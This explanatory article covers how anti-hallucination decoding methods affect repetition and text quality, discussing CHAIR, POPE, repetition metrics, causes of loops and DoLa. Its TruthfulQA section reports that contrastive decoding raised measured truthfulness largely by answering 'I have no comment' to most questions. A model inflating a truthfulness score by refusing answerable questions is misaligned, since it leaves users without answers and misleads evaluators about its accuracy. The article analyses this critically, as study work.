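# Repetition and text quality when language models are steered away from hallucination

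## How models choose words, and how hallucination and repetition are counted

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict how a passage continues. It writes by making that prediction repeatedly, adding a small piece of text each time. Most of the result is fluent, but some of it is false, and researchers call the false part hallucination. Because retraining a model is expensive, many researchers have tried to reduce hallucination by changing the prediction process while the model runs. These methods often lower the number of false statements, but several also make the model repeat itself, stop early or write in a different manner, so a text with fewer errors is not necessarily better. Comparing the methods requires some knowledge of how a model picks its words and how researchers count errors and repetition.

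### From scores to words

The pieces that a model adds are tokens: whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If there were only three candidates, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged.

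Decoding turns these scores into text, and *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways to do it. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token. It is simple and gives the same text every time, but it can miss a good sentence that begins with the second-best token. Beam search reduces that risk by keeping several partial texts, extending each one, and retaining those whose tokens have the highest combined probability. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Experimenters usually restrict the draw, either to the k most probable tokens (top-k) or to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (top-p, or nucleus sampling). They can also divide the logits by a number, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the leading token's probability in the example from 0.67 to 0.87,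 and a temperature above 1 would flatten the distribution.

The text ends when the model picks a special end-of-sequence (EOS) token or reaches the experimenter's length limit. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), a study of hallucinated objects in image descriptions, set the limit at 512 tokens. The EOS token has a logit like any other token, so a method that changes the logits can also change when the model stops.

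### Where an intervention can act

Between the input and the logits lies a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) on which much of this research relies. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token, the hidden state, and updates it before passing it on. Part of the update is attention, through which a token takes in information from the tokens before it. The layer computes three vectors for each token, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the others, turns the results into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average the values:

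$$\text{Attention} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V are matrices containing the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the dimension of each key. In a vision-language model, some tokens represent patches of the image, so the attention weights determine how much the next word depends on the image and how much on the words already written.

A decoding-time intervention changes one of these quantities while the model writes, without changing the trained network. Logit methods alter the final scores, for instance by comparing them with the scores from a deliberately weakened prediction. Attention methods alter the attention weights, usually to give the image more weight, as in *See Only When Needed* (Lei, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Hidden-state methods, also called activation steering, add a chosen direction to the hidden state at some layer, as in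 *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026).

Most of these methods have a steering strength, a number that scales the intervention. Even a small intervention can change the output under greedy decoding. In the three-token example, raising the second logit by slightly more than 1 changes which token the model chooses, and every later token then depends on that different choice. The natural comparison is therefore with the unmodified output, which is what the same model writes for the same prompt with the same decoding settings and the intervention off.

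### What counts as a hallucination

For text models, Wang and colleagues describe hallucination as plausible but factually incorrect content. *ChEF* (2023), an evaluation framework for models that handle images, uses an older and wider definition, under which hallucinated content is either nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. The two definitions suit different tasks, since an answer to a general question has to be factually correct, while readers can check a summary or caption against its source. Under the wider definition, a text that becomes nonsensical would count as a hallucination, although none of the usual counts of false objects would include it.

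Most research on hallucination with images concerns object hallucination, where a model names things that are not in the picture. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates objects that definitely contradict the image from objects whose presence can't be verified from it. Models can also get colours, numbers and positions wrong, but these errors are harder to check automatically, and the most common measures don't count them.

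### CHAIR and object recall

The standard count for captions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR-i} = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR-s} = \frac{\text{captions naming an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

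The program that computes it looks only for the 80 kinds of object that annotators have marked in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. It reduces plurals to singulars and maps synonyms to one label, so that "player" counts as a person, and it does not count a "hot dog" as a dog. It takes the list of objects in the image from both the outlines that annotators drew and the captions that people wrote. Rohrbach and colleagues used both because either source alone produced hallucination rates that were too high. People call many things a table that the annotators did not mark as a "dining table", and people writing captions often skip objects in plain view.

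One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", written for a picture without a bench. One of the three objects it names is absent, so its CHAIR-i is 0.33, and CHAIR-s counts the whole caption as hallucinated.

Captions of that period were single sentences, and between 7.4% and 17.7% of them contained a false object, depending on the model. Present-day models write whole paragraphs, and longer captions give them more chances to make a mistake. Lei and colleagues measured a CHAIR-s of 56.6% for unmodified LLaVA-1.5 with captions of up to 128 tokens. The decoding method also affects the rate. Widening the beam search from one partial text to five raised CHAIR-s from 10.8% to 12.2% for one of the 2018 models, although a wider beam lowered it for most of the others.

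Because CHAIR-i counts mentions, repetition can lower it. If the caption about the bench went on to say "the woman holds the cell phone" twice, it would contain seven object mentions instead of three, and CHAIR-i would fall from 0.33 to 0.14 with the bench still there. This matters in practice because Zohrabi and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 mentions real objects repeatedly more often than hallucinated ones. Repeating a hallucinated object would raise the score instead. CHAIR-s avoids this problem, but it counts one error the same as ten.

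Neither form registers what a caption omits. "This is a photograph" scores a perfect zero on both. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore reports object recall alongside CHAIR:

$$\text{object recall} = \frac{\text{objects in the image that the caption mentions}}{\text{all annotated objects in the image}}$$

Some researchers fold the two concerns into one number. Precision is the share of mentioned objects that are really there, which makes it the complement of CHAIR-i if both count the same mentions. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) builds on the F-score, which combines precision and recall:

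$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

When β is 1, precision and recall have equal weight, and a larger β favours recall. A combined score makes it easy to rank methods, but it can stay the same when a method misses fewer objects and mentions more false ones, so the separate figures are more informative.

### POPE

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that CHAIR scores are unstable when the prompt is reworded. Changing the prompt from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image" raised the CHAIR-s of LLaVA, the forerunner of LLaVA-1.5, from 32.7% to 62.7%. Two models also swapped places on CHAIR-i. Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), replaces free writing with yes-or-no questions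 such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present.

The absent objects come from three sampling schemes. The random split uses any absent object, the popular split uses those most frequent in the whole image collection, and the adversarial split uses those that often appear with the objects in the picture. The last two reflect how models err. In the models Li and colleagues examined, roughly half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in MSCOCO. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that the full benchmark uses 500 images from each of three collections, with six questions per image in each split, for a total of 27,000 questions.

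Researchers report accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (the F-score with β at 1), and sometimes the share of "yes" answers. That share deserves more attention, because a model can reach an F1 in the high sixties without using the picture at all. A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT, one of the models in the original test, had an F1 of 66.68% and an accuracy of 50.03% on the random split.

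The score also depends on how the evaluator reads the answer. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 questions and scored the same answers by two rules. The model's vocabulary has several tokens for "yes" and "no", which differ in capitalization and in whether they begin with a space. The first rule compared the logits of lower-case "yes" and "no" without the space, two tokens that the model never produced. The second covered eight variants, including the two that the model did produce. Switching from the first rule to the second raised F1 on the adversarial split from 76.08 to 82.21 and lowered the share of "yes" answers from 76% to 45%. The 6.13-point difference is larger than the adversarial gain that five of the six papers they surveyed reported for their own methods. None of the six states its rule, so it is unknown whether any of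 those gains depend on it.

POPE cannot measure the quality of longer text because each answer is one word. Jayakumar and Thilak let the model generate exactly one token. A method that makes the model repeat itself endlessly in long captions could therefore still score very well on POPE.

### Counting repetition

Measures of repetition work on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A text of T tokens contains T − n + 1 of them. If U_n is the number of different n-grams, then

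$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{U_n}{T-n+1} \qquad \text{rep-}n = 1-\frac{U_n}{T-n+1}$$

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020) calls this measure rep-n. The simplest measure related to distinct-n is the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

The text "a dog on a mat a dog on a mat" has ten words but only four different ones (a, dog, on, mat). It has nine pairs of adjacent words but only five different ones, because "a dog", "dog on", "on a" and "a mat" each occur twice and "mat a" occurs once.

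| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 4 different words / 10 words | 0.40 |
| distinct-2 | 5 different pairs / 9 pairs | 0.56 |
| rep-2, counting only surplus copies | 4 surplus pairs / 9 pairs | 0.44 |
| rep-2, counting every occurrence of a repeated pair | 8 pairs / 9 pairs | 0.89 |

The last two rows describe the same text, and researchers use both definitions under nearly the same name. The surplus count includes only the second "a dog" as repetition, while the other count includes both. Zohrabi and colleagues give formulas for both, calling the surplus version RE-n and the other Rep-n, so their Rep-n is not the rep-n defined above. For unmodified captions, they report an RE-2 of 0.094 and a Rep-2 of 0.100. But a pair that occurs twice adds one to the first count and two to the second, so Rep-2 should normally be close to double RE-2. The reported values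 would fit the formulas only if a typical repeated pair occurred about sixteen times in a caption of about 91 tokens. The Rep-2 figure more likely comes from a third way of counting, perhaps the share of distinct pairs that recur. Comparing rep-n values across papers therefore requires checking the formula, and preferably the code.

Distinct-n has variants too. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), which introduced the measure, divided by the number of tokens rather than n-grams, which would make distinct-2 in the example 5/10. The difference shrinks as texts get longer. In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) showed that the score also falls with length, because words such as "the" and "of" have to recur in any long passage. They proposed dividing by the number of different tokens expected in a text of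 that size. Without such a correction, a method will seem to make captions more repetitive if it merely lengthens them, or more varied if it shortens them. The type-token ratio has the same bias.

The repetition score also depends on whether researchers measure each text separately and average the results, as Zohrabi and colleagues do, or pool all the texts first. Pooled captions score as repetitive if they merely share an opening such as "The image features".

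Two other measures help detect loops. The longest repeated span is the length of the longest passage that occurs more than once. In the example, that passage is "a dog on a mat", so the length is five words. The diversity score in *Click* (2023) is the product of distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4. For the example, this is 5/9 × 5/8 × 5/7, or about 0.25, which is lower than any of the three factors.

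Perplexity approaches quality from another side and asks how surprising the text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

If the scoring model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Garbled text scores high, so many researchers take a low value as a sign of fluency, but repetitive text also scores low. After a phrase has repeated a few times, the next word is nearly certain and the perplexity falls towards 1. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) includes a comparison in which perplexity alone would favour the more repetitive texts. Texts from one model had a rep-2 of 44.2% and a perplexity of 9.90, while texts from another had a rep-2 of only 3.9% and a perplexity of 18.26.

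"Perplexity" can refer to two different tests. One measures how well the model under study predicts text written by people. The other scores text written by the model under study, ideally using a separate model, since an intervention may have distorted the first model's own probabilities. Only the second test gives direct evidence about the quality of the output.

### Close to the original, or good?

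Papers on these methods often state that an intervention "preserves" quality or fluency. This can mean that the text is close to the output without the intervention or that it is good, and different measurements support each claim.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, measure both closeness and goodness. They measure closeness by comparing how often nouns, verbs and other parts of speech occur in the modified and unmodified texts, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. They measure goodness by having a large language model rate the naturalness of each text from 0 to 2. How well such ratings and the simpler counts agree with human readers has to be tested separately. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, also rate fluency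 from 0 to 2, and they report the change from the unsteered model on the same prompts. This change is a weak measure of closeness because it can be zero even when the two texts have no sentence in common.

Closeness to the original model's output is not a reliable measure of text quality. A model can already loop without any intervention, and a method that stays close to it will keep the loop. A text can also move far from the original and be just as good or better. For example, any method that removes an invented bench has to change the sentence that mentions it, and may well change the rest of the paragraph, so it would score worse if judged on closeness alone.

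Closeness inside the network is even weaker evidence. Lei and colleagues prove that their method changes the attention weights very little when its strength is small, and not at all when a test of the model's uncertainty leaves the method switched off. They present this as a guarantee of non-interference and say that the method preserves fluency. But the proof covers attention at a single step, and a small shift can change which of two closely ranked tokens the model picks. They report results on CHAIR, POPE, another yes-or-no benchmark and running speed, but don't measure fluency, repetition or caption length, so their experiments don't test the claim about fluency, though it may be true.

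Papers often make the same kind of argument from a perplexity close to the baseline. *VISPA* (2026), which steers models towards chosen human values, reports a perplexity of 16.05, against 13.98 without steering, and takes this as a sign of minimal degradation. The figure shows that the texts are about as predictable as before. But garbled passages raise perplexity and loops lower it, so texts with an average near the baseline could in principle contain some of both.

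Averaging the repetition measures can also hide damage. Zohrabi and colleagues report a mean distinct-2 of 0.906 for unmodified LLaVA-1.5. If 500 captions had that mean, and an intervention sent ten of them into loops with a distinct-2 of 0.10 but left the rest unchanged, the mean would fall only to 0.890. Most readers would take that drop for noise, yet one caption in fifty would be unusable. Counting the texts that pass a repetition threshold, or that reach the token limit without an EOS token, would reveal the problem.

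## Why generated text falls into loops

Language models repeat themselves even without an intervention, especially when the decoding method always favours the most probable text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known description of this problem in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue the opening lines of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase.

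| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Greedy decoding produced a loop in almost three out of four texts. The perplexities are evidence against the explanation that beam search misses better texts with an even higher probability. Human writing is much less probable per token than the looping text, so a more thorough search would move further away from it. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious and so choose less predictable words. That would explain why the most probable text is dull, but not why it repeats itself word for word.

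Sampling from all tokens nearly eliminates loops, but the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and their combined probability is high enough that the model occasionally picks one and the text becomes incoherent. Loops are also less of a problem in tasks such as translation, where the input determines most of the output. A one-sentence caption is similarly constrained, but a paragraph about a photograph leaves the model more freedom, particularly after it has named the obvious objects.

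### Each repeat makes the next more likely

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that the probability of a phrase rises each time the phrase recurs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) named this self-reinforcement in *Learning to Break the Loop* and measured it with a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They put up to 100 copies of a sentence into the context and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities then rose almost steadily to a ceiling.

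The effect appeared in sentences from Wikipedia and books, and even in strings of random tokens. It was stronger for sentences that had a high probability to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which helps explain why its output is so prone to loops.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the measurement to 200 copies and eleven newer open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probability of continuing the loop rose steeply over the first few copies, and in most models it kept rising slowly after that. Researchers usually attribute this copying to induction heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

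Both experiments force the repeats on the model, so they show what happens in a loop but not how often loops begin. When Chen and Wang let models write freely with the developers' recommended sampling settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its answers to prompts for lists, tables and other structured text, but in none of its prose. According to *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), loops are most visible in long chats, in small models that people run on their own computers, and in models with compressed weights.

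Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by fine-tuning their model on artificial loops so that the probability of a sentence fell with each copy. The share of duplicate sentences in its greedy output dropped from 14.5% to 2.9%, which is good evidence that self-reinforcement sustains loops. They leave open why ordinary training produces the effect.

### Where the tendency comes from

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* locates the cause in language itself. The paper treats a model as a Markov chain, in which each word depends only on the word before it, and defines the inflow of a word j as the sum of its probabilities after every possible preceding word i:

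$$\text{inflow}(j)=\sum_i p(j \mid i)$$

Text can easily return to a high-inflow word from almost anywhere, and each time it does, it may repeat what followed that word before. The proposed remedy merges pairs such as "involved in" into single vocabulary items. Combined with sampling, it gave a rep-n of 0.156, compared with 0.215 for temperature sampling alone.

The weak point of the high-inflow explanation is its Markov assumption. If the next word depends only on the last one, its probability is the same on the tenth repeat as on the first, so self-reinforcement cannot occur. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, found a second problem. The study started models from 96 random pairs of tokens, repeatedly took the top choice given only the last two tokens, and recorded where each sequence ended. In 12 of 13 usable models,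 the most common endpoint had a high inflow. But frequent tokens tend to have a high inflow anyway. When each endpoint was compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, its inflow was higher in only one model.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace the problem to the training text. They sorted each of five datasets by rep-2, divided it into six parts and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. Li and colleagues also tried hiding repeated phrases from the attention mechanism during training. This lowered rep-2 from 47.05% to 9.78%, while hiding the same number of random tokens lowered it only to 38.33%. Hiding repeated phrases also raised perplexity on human text from 21.98 to 28.26, because some repetition is useful for prediction,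 such as repeated mentions of generals in an article about a general.

They argue that repetition in the data underlies the other explanations. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that also repeat gave two-thirds of the improvement from merging all high-inflow pairs, while merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs worsened the results. In their tests, the fine-tuning method of Xu and colleagues lowered rep-2 by only about three points. They also dispute the claim by Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, that the cause is the standard training objective of making the training text as probable as possible. The GPT-2 with hidden repeats was trained with the same objective but repeated itself far less.

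This is the strongest causal evidence about training, but it doesn't show that the data is the only cause. Vera Zúñiga compared two models of similar size that had learned from the same collection of text. Pythia-160M fell into repeating a single token from 43% of the starting pairs, and GPT-Neo-125M from only 5%. The test uses a two-token window and no real text, and the models differ in other ways, so it shows only that data and size alone don't determine how often a model loops. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that models trained to imitate a larger reasoning model can loop often even when the larger one rarely does. The researchers point to errors in learning as a key cause.

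### Loops as a fallback

Repetition can reinforce itself only after a first repeat, which uncertainty may cause. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, gave models the beginnings of lists that were meant to have more items than exist, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. The models usually wrote correct items first, then false ones, and finally repeated earlier items. After the five real colours, every further item has to be false or repeated, but nothing in the prompt forces the false items to come before the repeats.

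Larger models in the same family produced fewer repeats and more false items. When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, its lists also contained fewer repeats and more falsehoods, along with fewer correct answers. Reducing repetition can therefore increase hallucination. They did not test whether reducing hallucination by changing the model's scores or hidden states can increase repetition.

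Newer models show a similar pattern. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, 2026) asked a small Gemma 4 model to list the 88 constellations, and it looped in seven of eight attempts. In one answer, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". *Circular Reasoning* (2026) traces loops in reasoning models to points where the reasoning gets stuck.

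### A path that loses dimensions

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, look for the cause in the network's internal dynamics. They treat writing as a path through a space of possible states and ask how many dimensions the path fills. If C(ε) is the share of pairs of points on the path that lie within a distance ε of each other, then the correlation dimension d is the exponent in

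$$C(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{d}$$

for small ε. A path that goes round and round a circle has a dimension of 1, even though the circle lies in a plane. In an example from Qwen3-4B-Base, the dimension dropped sharply as the text degenerated. Low dimensions also appeared when the experimenters held the entropy, or spread, of the next-token probabilities constant. A loop is therefore more than a steady loss of randomness.

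They then searched for directions that persist unusually long from token to token in the value vectors that attention averages, and weakened those directions while the model generated text. At temperature 0.7, the share of 1,000-token continuations that avoided collapse rose from 8% to 56%. Weakening random directions by the same amount worked less well.

The main results come from continuations of a single encyclopedia article, though an appendix adds others. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also define collapse by their own measure, a dimension of 8 or less, which they calculate from output probabilities rather than hidden states. The evidence for an internal cause is therefore mostly that the intervention worked.

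These explanations are largely compatible. Training data can give a model its tendency to copy, uncertainty can trigger the first repeat, and self-reinforcement can keep the loop going. An intervention at decoding time cannot change the training, but it can affect how a loop starts and whether it continues.

### How small a push is enough

Chen and Wang show that the probability of a loop surviving is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If q_t is the probability, under the chosen decoding method, that the model continues the loop at step t, then

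$$P(\text{loop survives } m \text{ tokens})=\prod_{t=1}^{m} q_t$$

The loop has a 12% chance of lasting 20 tokens if q is 0.9 for every token, and an 82% chance if q is 0.99. Adding 2.4 to the repeated token's logit at each step, with the other logits unchanged, raises q from 0.9 to 0.99. Adding 0.3 would raise q only to 0.924 and the chance of lasting 20 tokens to 21%.

Greedy decoding responds more abruptly. It never picks a repeated token whose logit is 0.3 below the best new token's, but it always picks that token once an intervention raises its logit by more than 0.3 relative to the new token's.

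Self-reinforcement can then sustain the loop. If one completed copy raised the repeated token's score by 0.5 relative to the new token's, the repeated token would lead by 0.2 even after the experimenter switched the intervention off, and the loop would continue.

Under greedy decoding, a loop continues only if every token in the repeated phrase is the most probable choice at its position, so a new loop is most likely to break where the repeated token has the smallest lead. Chen and Wang found that the typical token had a probability above 0.9 after the first copy, but it took between 5 and 71 copies, depending on the model, for half of the sentences to have every token above 0.9. Raising the probability of the repeated token at a few weak positions could therefore keep a new loop going until self-reinforcement had strengthened the rest.

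If every token remains available, sampling can always break a loop, but it may do so too late. At temperature 0.6 with no tokens excluded, Qwen3-4B still looped until it reached the 3,000-token limit in 53 of 360 structured texts. Excluding unlikely tokens can make a loop impossible to break. For example, nucleus sampling with p at 0.9 leaves only one candidate when a token has a probability of 0.9 or more.

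A small change can prevent a loop as easily as start one, so an intervention should raise the overall rate of loops only if it consistently favours repetition. It could do this in at least three ways. All three are hypotheses, because none of the experiments above tested a method designed to reduce hallucination.

### Raising words the text has already used

An intervention adds some amount, δ, to the logit of each token. The repeated token's lead over its strongest rival then changes by

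$$\Delta=\delta_{\text{repeated}}-\delta_{\text{rival}}$$

The lead of repeated words over new ones grows equally whether the method raises the scores of words already in the text or lowers the scores of new words. For example, a method that strengthens the influence of the image might raise the score of "dog" even after the caption has mentioned the dog.

Lowering the scores of new words is close to what these methods are meant to do. If a model is about to invent a bench and the intervention lowers the score of "bench", the next-best word may be one that the caption has already used. Ivgi and colleagues observed that repeats follow false items, which makes this explanation plausible. Repetition penalties, such as the one used with the layer-contrasting method DoLa, work in the opposite direction by lowering the scores of words already used.

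Researchers could test this mechanism by recording δ separately for used and unused tokens. They should record it before the text starts looping, because a loop itself changes the scores.

### Lowering the EOS token

The second route keeps the text going after it should have ended. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of generating the EOS token after each sentence, and so writes two sentences on average. Lowering the EOS logit by 2 would reduce that chance to 12% and raise the average to 8.4 sentences. The extra sentences come when there is the least left to report, so repetition seems most likely there. Under greedy decoding, the text continues until EOS has the highest score of any token, which may never happen once a loop is established.

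There is also some evidence that text repeats less when the model is more likely to stop early. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* includes a test in which adding 7 to the EOS logit gave a rep-n of 0.660, compared with 0.733 for greedy decoding. Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search loops less as the beam gets wider, but largely because the texts get shorter. At beam widths of 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately.

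Neither result proves that ending earlier prevents loops from starting, because repetition scores tend to fall in shorter texts. A better test would compare the modified and unmodified texts over the same number of opening tokens. If the extra repetition appeared only after the point where the unmodified text ended, the change in EOS would be the likely cause.

### Moving hidden states outside their usual range

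Activation steering usually adds the same vector at every token. The later layers learned to process the states that ordinary text produces, and training does little to constrain what they do with states far outside that range. If steering pushes the states that far, the model could produce garbled text, a loop or both.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii found that persistent directions contribute to collapse. Steering with a constant vector might therefore cause loops, since the vector has the same direction at every token. But their method subtracts the average over time before it looks for persistent directions, so it would remove a shift that was identical at every token and could detect only the further effects of the steering. They did not test this kind of steering.

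Lazaridis and colleagues provide more direct evidence that small internal changes can affect looping. They edited a few components in each of four Gemma 4 models, in one case three of 430,080 neurons. The number of loops on new prompts and random seeds fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. The edits reduced looping, so they don't show that a similar change could cause it. The ranking of the components also varied between looping texts, and the researchers did not identify a common circuit for loops.

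If the size of the displacement causes the loops, the damage should grow with steering strength, and a random vector of the same length should cause similar damage. If only the chosen direction produces loops, the more likely cause is that direction's effect on particular tokens, including EOS.

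## DoLa, which contrasts a model's layers, and its repetition penalty

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) is a logit method for reducing false statements. It compares the predictions of a model's final layer and an earlier layer, and favours the tokens whose probability grew most between them. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) noticed in *DoLa* that the method sometimes makes a model repeat itself, so they added a repetition penalty, though such penalties can also damage the text.

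### A strong model minus a weak one

DoLa adapts contrastive decoding, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues proposed in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022). Their method runs a large model, the expert, and a small one, the amateur, on the same text and scores each candidate token x by the difference

$$\text{score}(x)=\log p_{\text{expert}}(x)-\log p_{\text{amateur}}(x)$$

Subtracting a small model's prediction from a large model's was originally meant to reduce repetition. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so the subtraction should remove some of both faults. In one example, a text says that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, Hawaii, and continues "He was born in". The large model, called the expert, gives much of its probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" again, and only 0.1 to "1961". The small model, called the amateur, also gives the repeated names high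 probability, so the subtraction puts "1961" ahead.

Choosing tokens by the difference alone would produce nonsense. In the same example, the expert gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gives it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both are negligible, but their ratio is so large that "NetMessage" gets the highest score. Obvious tokens can score too low. The word "unicorn" is split into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero, below that of many bad continuations.

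The plausibility constraint deals with both problems by keeping only the tokens in

$$V=\{x : p_{\text{expert}}(x)\ge \alpha\,\max_w p_{\text{expert}}(w)\}$$

Li and colleagues set α at 0.1, so a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability to pass the filter. This means its logit can be at most 2.3 below the top token's. The filter removes "NetMessage", and after "unic" it leaves only "orn", which is then chosen whatever its score.

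With this filter, people judging coherence preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse. Its text was more varied than that of the other methods that search for high-scoring text, but less varied than text from nucleus sampling. For stories by a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, contrastive decoding had a diversity score of 0.83 and nucleus sampling had 0.94.

### From two models to two layers

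DoLa takes both of the predictions it contrasts from one model. Normally, only the hidden state of the final layer, N, passes through the vocabulary head, which produces the logits. DoLa also passes the hidden states of earlier layers through this head to get a next-token distribution q_j for each earlier layer j. This works without extra training because each layer mostly adds an adjustment to the state it receives.

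DoLa then chooses the early layer M whose prediction differs most from the final one. It measures the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL):

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

DoLa chooses which layer to contrast with the final one separately for each token, but only from the even-numbered layers in one range. Chuang and colleagues select the range for each task using validation data. For LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model released by Meta in 2023, the options were layers 0 to 15 and layers 16 to 31. "Layer 0" is the current token's representation before the first layer processes it.

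The score of a token is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, again with α at 0.1:

$$F(x)=\begin{cases}\log\dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x)\ge 0.1\,\max_w q_N(w)\\[2mm] -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A softmax turns these scores into next-token probabilities. The formula has no parameter for steering strength, so a user can adjust only the filter and the range of layers.

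Contrasting layers should produce more facts and fewer errors because factual knowledge seems to affect the prediction in later layers. When the right answer is "Olympia", a model may give the better-known city "Seattle" a high probability at every layer, while "Olympia" gains probability only in the upper ones. Subtracting the early prediction then favours "Olympia". Chuang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when LLaMA-7B named the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. Its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the upper layers, but those for "Nobel Prize", which it could copy from the question, settled around layer 20.

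### Truthfulness and refusals

The main test of DoLa in open-ended generation is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judge whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. The answer "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so a model could score 100% on truthfulness by giving that answer to every question.

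| Method | True | Informative | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified LLaMA-33B | 62.5% | 69.0% | 38.1% |
| Contrastive decoding, with LLaMA-7B as the amateur | 81.5% | 45.0% | 62.7% |
| DoLa | 56.4% | 92.4% | 8.2% |

Contrastive decoding raised truthfulness by 19 points, but refusals rose by almost 25 points. If all refusals counted as true, the share of questions that got a true answer other than a refusal fell from about 24% to 19%. With DoLa that share was about 48%, even though its truthfulness score was lower than the unmodified model's. DoLa also answered more questions falsely (43.6% instead of 37.5%), because it answered questions that the unmodified model had declined. In the other three LLaMA sizes, DoLa raised the truthfulness score as well.

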